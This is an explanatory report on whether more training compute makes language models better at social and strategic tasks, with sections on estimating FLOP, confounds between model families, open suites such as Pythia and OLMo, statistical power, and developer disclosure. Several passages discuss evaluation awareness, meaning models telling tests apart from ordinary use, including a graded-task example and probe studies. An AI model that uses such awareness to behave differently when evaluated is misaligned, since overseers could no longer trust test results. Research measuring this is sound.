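# Does more compute make language models better at social and strategic tasks? Comparing models within one family and across families

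## What is being compared, and why is it hard to credit a gain to compute?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Newer models have mostly taken more computation to train than older ones and have mostly done better on tests. Some of these tests cover social and strategic tasks, such as working out what a character in a story believes, telling a test from ordinary use, or choosing a word now because of another word that comes later. It is not yet clear how much of the improvement on such tasks comes from the extra computation, because training data, training methods and the tests themselves changed over the same years, and the developers of the strongest models rarely publish the figures that would help separate these causes.

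### How much compute goes into a model

Researchers usually measure a model's size by its number of parameters, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, the model predicts each token in turn across an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. The result is a base model, which does little except continue text. Given a question, it may write an answer or more questions.

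Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on sample conversations, on people's preferences between answers, or on problems whose solutions a computer can check. Training on checkable problems can teach a model to reason at length before it answers.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that all this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For the pretraining of a dense model, one in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, there is a convenient estimate:

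C ≈ 6ND

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token: about two to make the prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four to work out how to change the parameter afterwards. A model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used this estimate for the public models whose size and training data they could find out. The European Commission (2025) offers it to developers checking whether its rules apply to them.

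A smaller model can take more compute to train than a larger one. One of the Commission's worked examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Another has 600 million parameters but 36 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. The second model is less than a sixth the size of the first but took about 1.7 times as much compute. Parameter count can therefore stand in for compute on a chart only if the models were trained on the same number of tokens, or nearly the same.

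The formula also omits post-training, which needs a separate count. In mixture-of-experts models, each token passes through only some of the parameters, so N should count only those. Distillation is harder to account for. A small model trained to imitate a large one gets some of the benefit of the large one's training, but the Commission's method lets developers leave the large model's compute out of the small model's total. The method also excludes experiments that improved a model only through what the engineers learned from them. Two models with the same C may therefore have taken very different amounts of computation to develop.

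### What the tests ask

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want or know. Here the term refers only to behaviour on tests, not to inner experience. Psychologists have long tested it in children with the false-belief task, and *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) gave a version of that task to language models. In one story, David stores some wine in the garage and goes out for snacks. While he is gone, Marta moves the wine to the fridge. David comes back, and the text breaks off at "David thinks the wine is in the". A model that keeps track of David's belief should assign a higher probability to "garage" than to "fridge", although the wine is in the fridge.

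Each story also has versions in which the first character is present for the move, so the new location is the right answer. The researchers also varied the order in which the story mentions the two places, so a model can't easily score well by always favouring the first or the last one mentioned. They compared the probabilities that a model gives to the words for the two places, which works even for a base model that cannot hold a conversation.

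A second group of tests measures self-knowledge, a model's ability to report or use true facts about what it knows, its internal states and its situation. This includes evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed models the transcript of an interaction and asked questions such as "Was the above conversation an evaluation?" One transcript, taken from a benchmark, contains a request for an Excel profit-and-loss workbook and a notice that the final message will be graded. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro both labelled it a test because of that notice. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 labelled it practical work, on the grounds that real workflows also include review.

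Results on this task usually come as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "this is a test" score than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

The remaining group covers planning, strategic play and persuasion. In the smallest example, Hanna and Ameisen (2026, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*) gave models the words "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", but a model writes one token at a time, so it has to choose the article before the noun. "A" is much more common than "an" in English, so a model that did not look ahead would do best to write "a" every time. Writing "an" in the right places suggests that the upcoming noun is already affecting the choice of article.

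Hanna and Ameisen call this latent planning because the plan does not appear in the text. It requires an internal representation of the later word that causes the model to produce that word and also shapes the words that lead up to it. Being able to read the later word from the model's internal activity isn't enough. They point out that a researcher could also read a later number from a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6, and nobody would say that model plans.

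### Two kinds of comparison

A model family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer releases under one name and version. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 is an example. In a within-family sweep, researchers give the same test to several sizes of one family. The members usually share a training method and much of their data, so a difference in their scores has fewer possible explanations than a difference between families. Hanna and Ameisen tested several sizes of Qwen-3 to see how planning develops as models grow.

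A cross-family comparison gives the same test to models from different families or developers. It can cover a much wider range of compute and include many more models than a single open family, which typically comes in only three to five sizes by Ruan and colleagues' count. It is also the only way to include the leading commercial models, most of which have undisclosed sizes. However, the models differ in many ways besides compute. Sweeps within one family have a milder form of this problem, since developers do not always treat their small and large models alike, and a few research groups have built suites of models to avoid it.

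### What goes into a score

A simple model of a test score makes the difficulty easier to see. For a model in family f that took C operations to train:

score = a_f + b × log₁₀(C) + error

The slope b is the number of points that a tenfold increase in compute brings. Because compute is measured on a logarithmic scale, the step from 10²² to 10²³ FLOP counts as much as the step from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵, although the later step uses a hundred times as much additional compute.

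The family effect a_f includes everything that the members of a family share and other families lack, such as better-filtered text, a better architecture or a better post-training recipe. It also includes unearned advantages, such as test questions that leaked into the training data. The fit between a family and the wording of a test is included too, and can matter more than one might expect. Li and colleagues looked for the questions that best drew out evaluation awareness in each of six models. One question was in the best set for five of them but did no better than chance for the sixth, GPT-5.4. A researcher who had used only that question would have concluded that GPT-5.4 was far behind, but the gap would have had nothing to do with compute.

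The error term covers the remaining influences on the score, such as luck in the training run, the choice of test items and random variation in the answers. Ideally it is unrelated to compute. But if a developer distils its small models from its largest one, the small models score better than their own compute would suggest, which flattens the family's line and makes the estimate of b too low. A sweep removes the differences between families but not this bias.

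There is decent evidence that scores depend on both compute and model family. Ruan and colleagues collected standard benchmark results for 77 base models from 21 families, leaving post-trained versions out of their main analysis because instruction tuning would complicate it. They reduced the results to a few underlying measures, the first of which is close to a general ability score. Within each family whose compute they could estimate, that score rose nearly linearly with the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit), but families differed in how much ability they got from a given amount of compute. When Trott and colleagues grouped models by how similar their answers to the false-belief stories were, models from the same family tended to fall into the same group. Forty models from five families therefore provide much less evidence than forty independent observations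 would.

The formula above simplifies Ruan and colleagues' approach in two ways. It gives all families the same slope, while they let each family have its own. It also uses a straight line, which cannot continue forever on a test with a maximum score, so they fit an S-shaped curve to such tests.

### How a pooled line goes wrong

Suppose family A has two models, which score 50 and 54 at 10²² and 10²³ FLOP. Family B has better data and a richer developer, and its models score 70 and 74 at 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP. Within each family, the model with ten times the compute scores 4 points higher. A researcher who ignores the families and fits one least-squares line through all four models would estimate a gain of 8.8 points per tenfold increase in compute, more than double the gain within either family.

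Now swap the compute ranges and leave the scores alone, so that B is the family with the small budget.

| | 10²² | 10²³ | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | Slope within each family | Slope of one line through all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | A: 50 | A: 54 | B: 70 | B: 74 | 4 | 8.8 |
| Ranges swapped | B: 70 | B: 74 | A: 50 | A: 54 | 4 | −7.2 |

The pooled line now slopes downwards, as if compute did harm, and yet ten times the compute still brings 4 points in either family.

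In the first case, B's smaller model scores 16 points higher than A's larger one. Compute accounts for 4 of those points, since the two models are a tenfold step apart. The other 12 are the difference in family effects, which is the lead B would have over A at equal compute. The pooled line has no family term, so part of this difference ends up in its slope. That part is larger the more closely membership of B is associated with high compute. With this spacing the factor is 0.4, so the pooled slope is 4 + 0.4 × 12 = 8.8. After the swap, B's lead at equal compute is 28 points, but membership of B is now associated with low compute, so the slope is 4 − 0.4 × 28 = −7.2.

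A pooled line can fit the data well and still give a misleading prediction for one family's next model. In the first case, the pooled line has an R² of 0.93, but it predicts 84 points for a B model at 10²⁶ FLOP, whereas B's own trend predicts 78.

If the researcher adds a separate family effect for A and for B, the fitted slope is exactly 4. This works because each family has two models, and a family effect they share cannot explain the difference between them. With only one model from each family, the method cannot estimate the slope, because any slope fits the scores perfectly with some set of family effects. Comparisons of the leading models from different companies are close to this case.

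A study of evaluation awareness resembles the invented case. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models from four families with probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read information from a model's internal activations. They reported that the signal grows steadily with model size. However, three of the four families contributed only one or two sizes each. The main analysis also left out the Qwen models, which did not follow the trend and which the researchers suspected had seen benchmark data in training.

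In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) then compared more sizes within families. Across six sizes of Qwen 2.5, the best probe's AUROC rose and fell with no clear trend. Across three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, it fell from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.586 at 27 billion. Chaudhary and colleagues had used the later Gemma 3, so the two results do not strictly contradict each other. But the upward trend across families did not appear within either family Manek tested.

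### Compute thresholds in law

The answer matters outside research because some laws attach duties to training compute. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and its developer must assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission's text of *Article 51*, consolidated to July 2026, keeps that figure, though the Commission can also classify a model on other grounds and must amend the threshold if technical progress requires it. California's SB 53 sets the threshold for "frontier models" at 10²⁶ operations, and Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards it. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) still listed SB 53 as current law in mid-November 2026.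 Both thresholds presuppose that models trained with more compute tend to have more of the abilities of concern, even when different developers made them. Compute only has to correlate with ability for this to work. In the first invented case, a threshold of 5 × 10²³ FLOP would pick out the two strongest models, but after the swap it catches the models that score 50 and 54 and misses the ones that score 70 and 74.

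## Which model families allow a fair test of size?

Comparing models within one family is good evidence about the effect of size only if little else changes between sizes. Most developers have no reason to keep everything else the same, because they want the best model they can get at each size. If extra data or help from a larger model improves the small ones, they will use it. Research groups that build suites to study size end up with weaker models, but it is much easier to tell what caused a difference between them.

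### Pythia and its repeated runs

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, to study how models change with size and over training. All eight were trained on the same 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of English text, in the same order and with the same batch size. The group also trained a second set of models in the same eight sizes on a version of the Pile without near-duplicate documents.

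Biderman and colleagues put consistency ahead of performance when they designed the Pythia models. For example, every size uses a parallel arrangement of layers that developers generally advise against below 6 billion parameters. The models still did about as well as same-sized models from OPT, an earlier public family, so the consistency seems to have done little harm to performance. Because the data and code are public, outside researchers can also experiment on the training text, which they can't do with a family whose training text is secret. Biderman and colleagues reran the last 7% and 21% of training with most pronouns changed to feminine ones, which reduced gender bias on a targeted test.

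The models differ in more than size. The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, is about eight times lower for the largest model than for the smallest. The network's shape also varies, and the 1-billion-parameter model has fewer layers (16) than the 410-million-parameter model (24).

A model's size depends on whether the count includes the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back. Only 19 million of the smallest model's 70 million parameters lie outside these tables. The largest model is about 170 times as big as the smallest with the tables included, but about 600 times as big without them. Biderman and colleagues recommend leaving the tables out for most analyses. For the same difference in score between the two models, including them makes the slope of score against the logarithm of size about 25% steeper.

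A single training run per size can't show how much of a score is due to luck. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, repeated the training at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, for ten runs per size in total. Each run used a different random seed, which set the network's starting values and how the text was grouped into batches. Across these runs, larger models still consistently beat smaller ones on the tasks where models did better than guessing.

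The individual answers were less stable. Cohen's κ, an agreement score that is 0 at chance and 1 for identical answers, settled at about 0.5 between runs of the same size. On a four-option test with evenly spread answers, two such runs would choose the same option on only about 62% of the questions. Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters were also outliers, with sudden spikes in training error and with accuracy far from the average for their size. If a developer trains each size once and gets such a run, the trend will have a dip that size didn't cause. The smaller sizes had no such outliers, and van der Wal and colleagues did not repeat any model above 410 million parameters, so their runs can't show how common the problem is among the models that people use.

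### Separating parameters from training data

The final Pythia models all saw the same number of tokens. Since C ≈ 6ND, their compute differs only because N differs. It helps to write the score with a separate slope for each part:

score = a + b_N × log₁₀(N) + b_D × log₁₀(D)

Comparing models of different sizes trained on the same number of tokens gives an estimate of b_N, the gain from ten times the parameters. A developer with ten times the compute would normally increase both parameters (N) and training tokens (D). If each grows by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, the gain is (b_N + b_D)/2, where b_D is the gain from ten times the tokens. This may be larger or smaller than b_N.

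Checkpoints, which are copies of a model's parameters saved at different points in a training run, make it possible to estimate b_D. Testing a series of them varies the amount of training while the model's size and architecture stay the same. Pythia has 154 checkpoints for each model size: one from before training, ten from the first 512 steps, and then one every 1,000 steps.

Checkpoints from models of different sizes also allow comparisons at equal compute. The 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model at the end of training, the 2.8-billion model halfway through and the 6.9-billion model about a fifth of the way through had each used roughly 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. A difference between them reflects how that compute was divided between model size and training data.

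Checkpoints from a single model can cover a wide range of training compute. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) used ten checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, a fully open model, spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 billion to about 4 trillion training tokens. The last checkpoint had used about 4,000 times as much compute as the first. The study then checked its results on two sizes of Pythia.

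The most important problem with this method is probably the learning rate. Developers usually lower it over the course of a run, and scores tend to improve as it falls. A checkpoint from the middle of a long run is therefore likely to be worse than a model whose run was planned to end there, so comparing checkpoints overstates the benefit of more data. Checkpoints from one run also share a seed and a history, so twenty of them provide much less evidence than twenty independently trained models.

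More training doesn't always help, either. In the PolyPythias runs, accuracy fell between about 10,000 and 100,000 training steps at every size except 410 million parameters, and it fell most in the smallest models. Van der Wal and colleagues link the fall to "saturation", in which a small network's representation is too narrow for the range of words it has to predict. A researcher who tested only the 14-million-parameter model might conclude that more compute generally lowers accuracy.

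Checkpoint files can also contain simple errors, which are worth checking for. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) left out 10 of 40 checkpoints of BLOOM, an older public family, because the files were byte-for-byte duplicates and there was no way to tell which training step each one came from.

### OLMo and the newer open suites

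Pythia's largest model was trained with only about 2 × 10²² FLOP, roughly a thirtieth of the compute used for Llama 3 8B. The Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models are much closer to current practice, and their training data, code and checkpoints are public. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the main sizes are 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, and the developers also used a 1-billion model for experiments. The 1-billion and 7-billion models make a well-matched pair because they were each trained on about 4 trillion tokens in the main stage of pretraining. The 13-billion and 32-billion models were trained for longer.

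After the main stage, the developers trained every size on a smaller, higher-quality mixture of text. This improved the 1-billion model's benchmark results by 37.0%, the 7-billion model's by 18.7%, the 13-billion model's by 15.9% and the 32-billion model's by 12.3%. The smaller models gained more, which narrowed the gap between sizes. Comparing sizes before this stage and comparing them after it are both valid, but they answer different questions, so a study should report which checkpoints it used.

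OLMo also has public checkpoints from post-training, which is unusual. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists them for all four sizes of OLMo 2: the base model, the model after training on sample conversations, the model after training on preferences, and the final version. The study also recorded the exact version of every file it downloaded, which is sensible because developers can replace files without changing a model's name.

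*Olmo 3* (2025) makes public the whole development process of a newer generation, but only at 7 and 32 billion parameters. Two sizes are enough to estimate a slope but not to check whether the trend is linear. The 7-billion model is better suited to a checkpoint sweep. Its first training stage covered 5.93 trillion tokens, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), and later stages added 150 billion. The mixture of text changes between stages, so a sweep that spans them varies the data as well as the amount of training. *Represented but misread* (2026) used three separate lines of post-training that start from the same 7-billion base model, so size and pretraining are held fixed.

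Two fully open releases from autumn 2026 are useful additions to Pythia but don't replace it. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) includes its training data and checkpoints from each stage of post-training, which are more useful for following one model through its development than for comparing sizes. *SwaFlow* (2026) is more like Pythia, with 386 saved training states, a public data order, and the option for anyone to resume training from any state. But its models are flow language models, which produce text by gradually transforming noise, so a trend in them may not hold for models that predict one token after another.

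### Unequal training data in Llama, Qwen and Gemma

Most within-family sweeps use Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen or Google's Gemma, because these models are stronger and their parameters are freely available. But their training text is secret, and they have no public series of pretraining checkpoints like Pythia's.

Of these families, Llama 3 comes closest to varying size while holding training tokens fixed. Its models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters each trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so training compute ranges from about 7 × 10²³ to 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. As usual, the learning rate falls with size. *A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025) lists a peak rate for the largest model that is a little over a quarter of the rate for the smallest.

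Three sizes are too few to show whether the return to compute declines, though. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 69.4%, 83.6% and 87.3%, from the smallest model to the largest. The score rises by about 15 points per tenfold increase in size between the first two models and by about 5 between the last two. This could be a real decline in the return to compute, or the test could have too few hard questions to separate the larger models.

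Qwen 1.5 has eight dense sizes, from 0.5 to 110 billion parameters, but comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size because the amount of training data also varies. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) lists 2.4 trillion tokens for models up to 4 billion parameters, 4.0 trillion for those from 7 to 32 billion, and 3.0 trillion for the 72-billion model. Compute therefore doesn't grow in proportion to size. It grows 2.9 times between the 4 and 7-billion models, where size grows 1.75 times, but only 1.7 times between the 32 and 72-billion models, where size grows 2.25 times.

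The training figures are a little uncertain. Hackenburg and colleagues' table lists 4.0 trillion tokens for the 110-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5 model, but the compute beside it matches 3.0 trillion. The developer's *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) gives 3 trillion for the whole Qwen 1.5 generation. In Qwen 2, the smallest model was trained on 12 trillion tokens and the other dense models on 7 trillion. The developers saw no significant gain from the 12-trillion-token dataset, which had a looser quality filter, so the token count alone would exaggerate the small model's advantage.

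Larger Gemma 3 models are trained on more tokens. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives 2 trillion tokens for the 1-billion-parameter model, 4 trillion for the 4-billion, 12 trillion for the 12-billion and 14 trillion for the 27-billion. From the smallest to the largest, parameters grow 27 times and compute about 190 times. In the equation above, a tenfold step in size comes with roughly a fourfold step in data, so a slope fitted to size alone includes about 0.6 × b_D. Such a sweep is a valid test of compute if the horizontal axis shows compute, but it can't separate the effect of parameters from that of data.

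The 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model also differs from the others in more than size. It has no vision encoder, the component that turns images into input for the network, and it handles texts only a quarter as long.

### Distillation and double parameter counts

Distillation is a worse problem than unequal token counts, which are visible and easy to correct for. In distillation, the small model learns from the probabilities that a larger model, the teacher, gives to many possible next tokens, rather than only from the token that actually came next, so it gets more information per token.

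*Gemma 2* (2024) directly measures the benefit of distillation, which means training a model with the help of a teacher model. The Gemma team trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens twice, once in the ordinary way and once with a 7-billion-parameter teacher. The teacher raised the average score on three benchmarks from 60.3 to 67.7. The team also compared smaller models by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. A 400-million-parameter model trained with a teacher reached a perplexity of 17, the same as a 1-billion-parameter model, two and a half times larger, trained without one.

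Gemma 2 is a poor family for a size sweep because Google used distillation for the released 2-billion and 9-billion models but not for the 27-billion one, which gives the smaller models an advantage. Manek found that evaluation awareness fell between the 2-billion and 27-billion models, but this is weak evidence that size itself caused the fall, because the larger model was also trained by a different method and on 6.5 times as many tokens.

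Google distilled all four sizes of Gemma 3, which makes the family more consistent than one in which only some sizes were distilled. But nobody knows whether distillation helped each size equally, and the compute total for each size still excludes the teacher's compute.

Adding the teacher's compute to the student's would not fix this, because a larger teacher doesn't always help the student more. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) reports that students improved even with teachers weaker than themselves. In one comparison with 300 billion training tokens, a 3.8-billion-parameter teacher produced a better student than an 8-billion-parameter teacher did.

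Llama has the same problem at its lower end. Meta made Llama 3.2 1B by pruning a larger model, which means removing parts of a trained network and training what remained. *AdditiveLLM* (2025) notes that the 1B model's pretraining also used outputs from the 8-billion and 70-billion Llama 3.1 models. Adding it to the three larger Llamas would widen the range of sizes eightfold, but it would also put a model that inherited training from larger ones at the end of the line, where it would affect the slope most.

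The dense Qwen 3 base models allow a fairly good test of size, because training differs between sizes only after pretraining. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes six dense models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, all pretrained in the same three stages on about 36 trillion tokens. Some of that text came from earlier Qwen models, which wrote synthetic examples and extracted text from documents. All sizes shared this text, so it should raise scores across the family and leave the effect of size mostly unchanged.

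The post-trained versions do not allow a fair test of size. Only the 32-billion-parameter model and the largest mixture-of-experts model went through all four stages of post-training. The developers trained the five smaller dense models to imitate those two, because this gave better results in a tenth of the computing time. The chat versions at 14 and 32 billion parameters therefore differ in training method as well as size. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing base models or by giving every base model the same post-training, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with open models.

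Mixture-of-experts models are hard to place on a size axis because they use only some of their parameters for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion per token. Its total count places it next to the 32-billion dense model and its active count next to the 4-billion model, but the developers found its base version comparable to their 14-billion dense model. Counting only active parameters, it used about a fifth of that dense model's FLOP. The difference comes from the architecture, which therefore confounds any trend line fitted to dense and mixture-of-experts models together, even within one family.

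Gemma 4's models also differ in design, which makes the effect of size harder to isolate. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives the two smallest models "effective" sizes of 2.3 and 4.5 billion parameters but total sizes of 5 and 8 billion, because much of each model consists of lookup tables. The 12-billion model has no separate encoders for images and sound, while the 31-billion model has an image encoder. In general, the newest families are becoming less suitable for testing the effect of size, because developers fit each model to the hardware it will run on.

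### Small models near chance

A controlled suite is of little use if its models can't do the task at all. In the PolyPythias runs, models of every size did about as well as random guessing on four of the eight tasks, including a test of commonsense reasoning about pronouns. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) left out Pythia models below 410 million parameters because they performed poorly.

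Stronger families have this problem on harder tests. Gemma 3 1B scored 19.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-option science questions where guessing gives 25%. Social tasks are no easier. The 41 open models that Trott and colleagues tested on false-belief stories averaged 56.4% on a choice between two places, where guessing gives 50%.

If several small models all score at chance, the line through their scores is flat whether or not more compute is improving them internally. Removing these models is reasonable, but it narrows the range of sizes and makes the remaining slope harder to measure.

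### How large a slope can a small sweep detect?

Suppose a researcher tests three sizes of one family, with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters and equal training data, on 200 yes/no questions each. For a model near 50% accuracy, the standard error of the score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The standard error of the fitted slope is

SE(b) = 3.5 / √Σ(x − x̄)²

where x is the base-10 logarithm of size. The three values of x are one unit apart, so the sum is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, and the standard error is 3.5/1.41 = 2.5 points per tenfold increase.

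By the usual 5% standard, an estimated slope counts as different from zero if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or 4.9 points per tenfold increase in parameters. A true slope of 4.9 would pass that test only half the time. To pass it 80% of the time, the true slope must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 7 points per tenfold increase, which is a 14-point improvement between 1 and 100 billion parameters.

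The same calculation for real families, again with 200 questions per model, shows how much the choice of sizes matters.

| Sizes tested | Slope needed for an 80% chance of detection (points per tenfold increase in size) |
|---|---|
| Invented family: 1B, 10B, 100B | 7.0 |
| Llama 3: 8B, 70B, 405B | 8.2 |
| OLMo 2: 7B, 13B, 32B | 21.1 |
| OLMo 2 with the 1B model added | 9.0 |
| Qwen 3: six dense sizes, 0.6B to 32B | 7.1 |
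| Pythia: eight sizes, 70M to 12B | 4.8 |
| Pythia: six sizes from 410M up | 8.1 |

Trott and colleagues estimated a gain of about 8 points per tenfold increase in parameters across their pooled sample. A trend of that size would be borderline detectable in most single families and nearly undetectable in the three main sizes of OLMo 2. Many sweeps that found "no effect of scale" could be too small to detect one.

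These thresholds are too low because they account for chance variation from the choice of questions but not from training. If runs that differ only in their seed had true scores with a standard deviation of 3 points, the invented family would need a slope of 9.2 points. Even with unlimited questions, the threshold would still be 5.9 points, and only more training runs or more model sizes would lower it further.

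The thresholds also treat the questions as independent, but Trott and colleagues' 192 passages are 16 versions each of 12 scenarios. If a model's answers within a scenario had a correlation of just 0.1, the 192 passages would measure its accuracy only about as precisely as 77 independent ones. However, giving every model size the same questions makes the slope more precise, because an unusually hard scenario lowers all the scores together and leaves the slope mostly unchanged.

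### How the families compare

The grades below rate how well each family suits a sweep over size, not the quality of its models. "Data" covers whether token counts are equal and whether the text is public, and "recipe" covers everything else in pretraining. "Above chance" is a judgement based on general benchmarks and, where they exist, results on false-belief stories.

| Suite | Data | Recipe | Post-training | Range of sizes | Above chance |
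|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Good: same public text, same order | Good: only learning rate and network shape vary | None: base models only | Good: eight sizes, 70M–12B | Poor on harder tasks |
| PolyPythias | Good: public text, ten seeds per size | Good | None: base models only | Poor: 14M–410M | Poor |
| OLMo 2 | Fair: public text, unequal token counts | Fair: last stage helps small models more | Good: public checkpoint after each stage | Fair: four sizes, 1B–32B | Good at 13B |
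| OLMo 3 | Good: public text | Good | Good: public stages, several branches at 7B | Poor: two sizes, 7B and 32B | Good |
| Llama 3 and 3.1 | Fair: about 15T tokens each, secret text | Good, unless Llama 3.2 1B is added | Fair: final versions only | Good: three sizes, 8B–405B | Good |
| Qwen 1.5 | Poor: 2.4T to 4.0T tokens, secret text | Fair: few details | Fair: final versions only | Good: eight sizes, 0.5B–110B | Fair: smallest are weak |
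| Qwen 2 | Poor: 12T tokens at 0.5B, 7T at other dense sizes | Fair: mixture model grown from the 7B | Fair: final versions only | Good: four dense sizes, 0.5B–72B | Fair: smallest are weak |
| Qwen 2.5 | Fair: about 18T tokens, secret text | Fair: few details | Fair: final versions only | Good: seven sizes, 0.5B–72B | Fair: smallest are weak |
| Qwen 3 | Fair: about 36T tokens each, secret text | Good among dense models | Poor: smaller models imitate larger ones | Good: six dense sizes, 0.6B–32B | Good except the smallest |
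| Gemma 2 | Poor: 2T to 13T tokens, secret text | Poor: 2B and 9B distilled, 27B not | Fair: final versions only | Fair: three sizes, 2B–27B | Fair: 2B is weak |
| Gemma 3 | Poor: 2T to 14T tokens, secret text | Fair: all sizes distilled | Fair: all sizes learn from a larger teacher | Fair: four sizes, 1B–27B | Fair: 1B at chance on hard tests |
| Gemma 4 | Poor: secret text and token counts | Poor: design changes between sizes | Fair: final versions only | Fair: four dense sizes, 2.3B–31B | Good |

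## What can be learned from models whose size is secret?

Even the largest models in the open families suited to comparing sizes were trained with far less compute than the strongest models. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, estimates that xAI's Grok-3 was trained with 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about twelve times its figure for Llama 3.1 405B. For most leading commercial models, outsiders have test scores and a release date but no parameter count, token count or description of the training method. Researchers can estimate the missing compute, or they can study how scores on different tests correlate without using compute at all. Both approaches are useful mainly for prediction and give much weaker evidence about what caused an improvement.

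### What developers disclose

The December 2025 edition of Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores 13 large AI developers on 100 indicators of openness. Six of them (Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI) scored zero on basic model information, which includes size, architecture and components.

This question depends on training data and training compute, which Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) list among the most opaque topics in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. They also found that no company adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the tests it reports, so outsiders can't rule out that a model was trained on the test questions. AI21 Labs reported its training compute in 2024 (6.00 × 10²³ FLOP) but not in 2025.

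The index's average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025. This probably overstates how much more secretive the companies became, because the index changed its indicators in 2025 and made several of them stricter. Four of the 13 companies were also new, and they scored between 14 and 32. Without them, the average would be about 49. Still, some of the decline looks real, since Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37.

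Releasing a model's parameters doesn't guarantee openness about how it was made. Alibaba, which makes Qwen, scored only 26, and DeepSeek scored 32.

### Estimating compute from outside

When a developer gives the number of parameters and training tokens, the 6ND formula is enough. Without them, an outsider can sometimes work from the hardware. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives the example of iGPT-L, an OpenAI image model that trained for roughly 2,500 V100-days, the equivalent of 2,500 Nvidia V100 chips running for one day. Each chip can perform at most 125 trillion operations per second. If training achieved 30% of that speed, the total is

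2,500 × 86,400 seconds × (125 × 10¹²) × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

The 30% is an assumption. Large training runs typically reach 30–50% of the maximum speed, and at 50% the estimate would be 1.35 × 10²² FLOP. An error of this size is tolerable on a logarithmic scale, but the estimate gets much worse when the number of chips and the length of the run are also guesses.

Epoch AI estimates from secondhand reports that GPT-4 was trained with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It sorts its estimates into three grades, which it expects to be right to within a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in 90% of cases, and it uses GPT-4 as an example of the least certain grade. Taken literally, that gives GPT-4 a 90% range of 7 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

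Multiplying the GPT-4 estimate by ten gives about 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP for GPT-4.5, but the factor of ten is uncertain. A news summary, *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big*, suggests "possibly 10x more" computation based on a general remark by OpenAI about orders of magnitude, and it compares GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o, not GPT-4. A commentator quoted by the blogger lennxa in *GPT-4.5* does compare it with GPT-4, but says that such estimates do not rest on any released numbers. Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4.5 is 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than a third of the figure obtained by multiplying. Version numbers are not a reliable guide to compute either, since Epoch AI argues that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5.

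The lower figure for GPT-4.5 comes from its test scores. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute it knew. It then found the compute at which each curve reaches GPT-4.5's score and took the median across benchmarks. To check the method, it hid the compute of known models and estimated it from their scores. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴.

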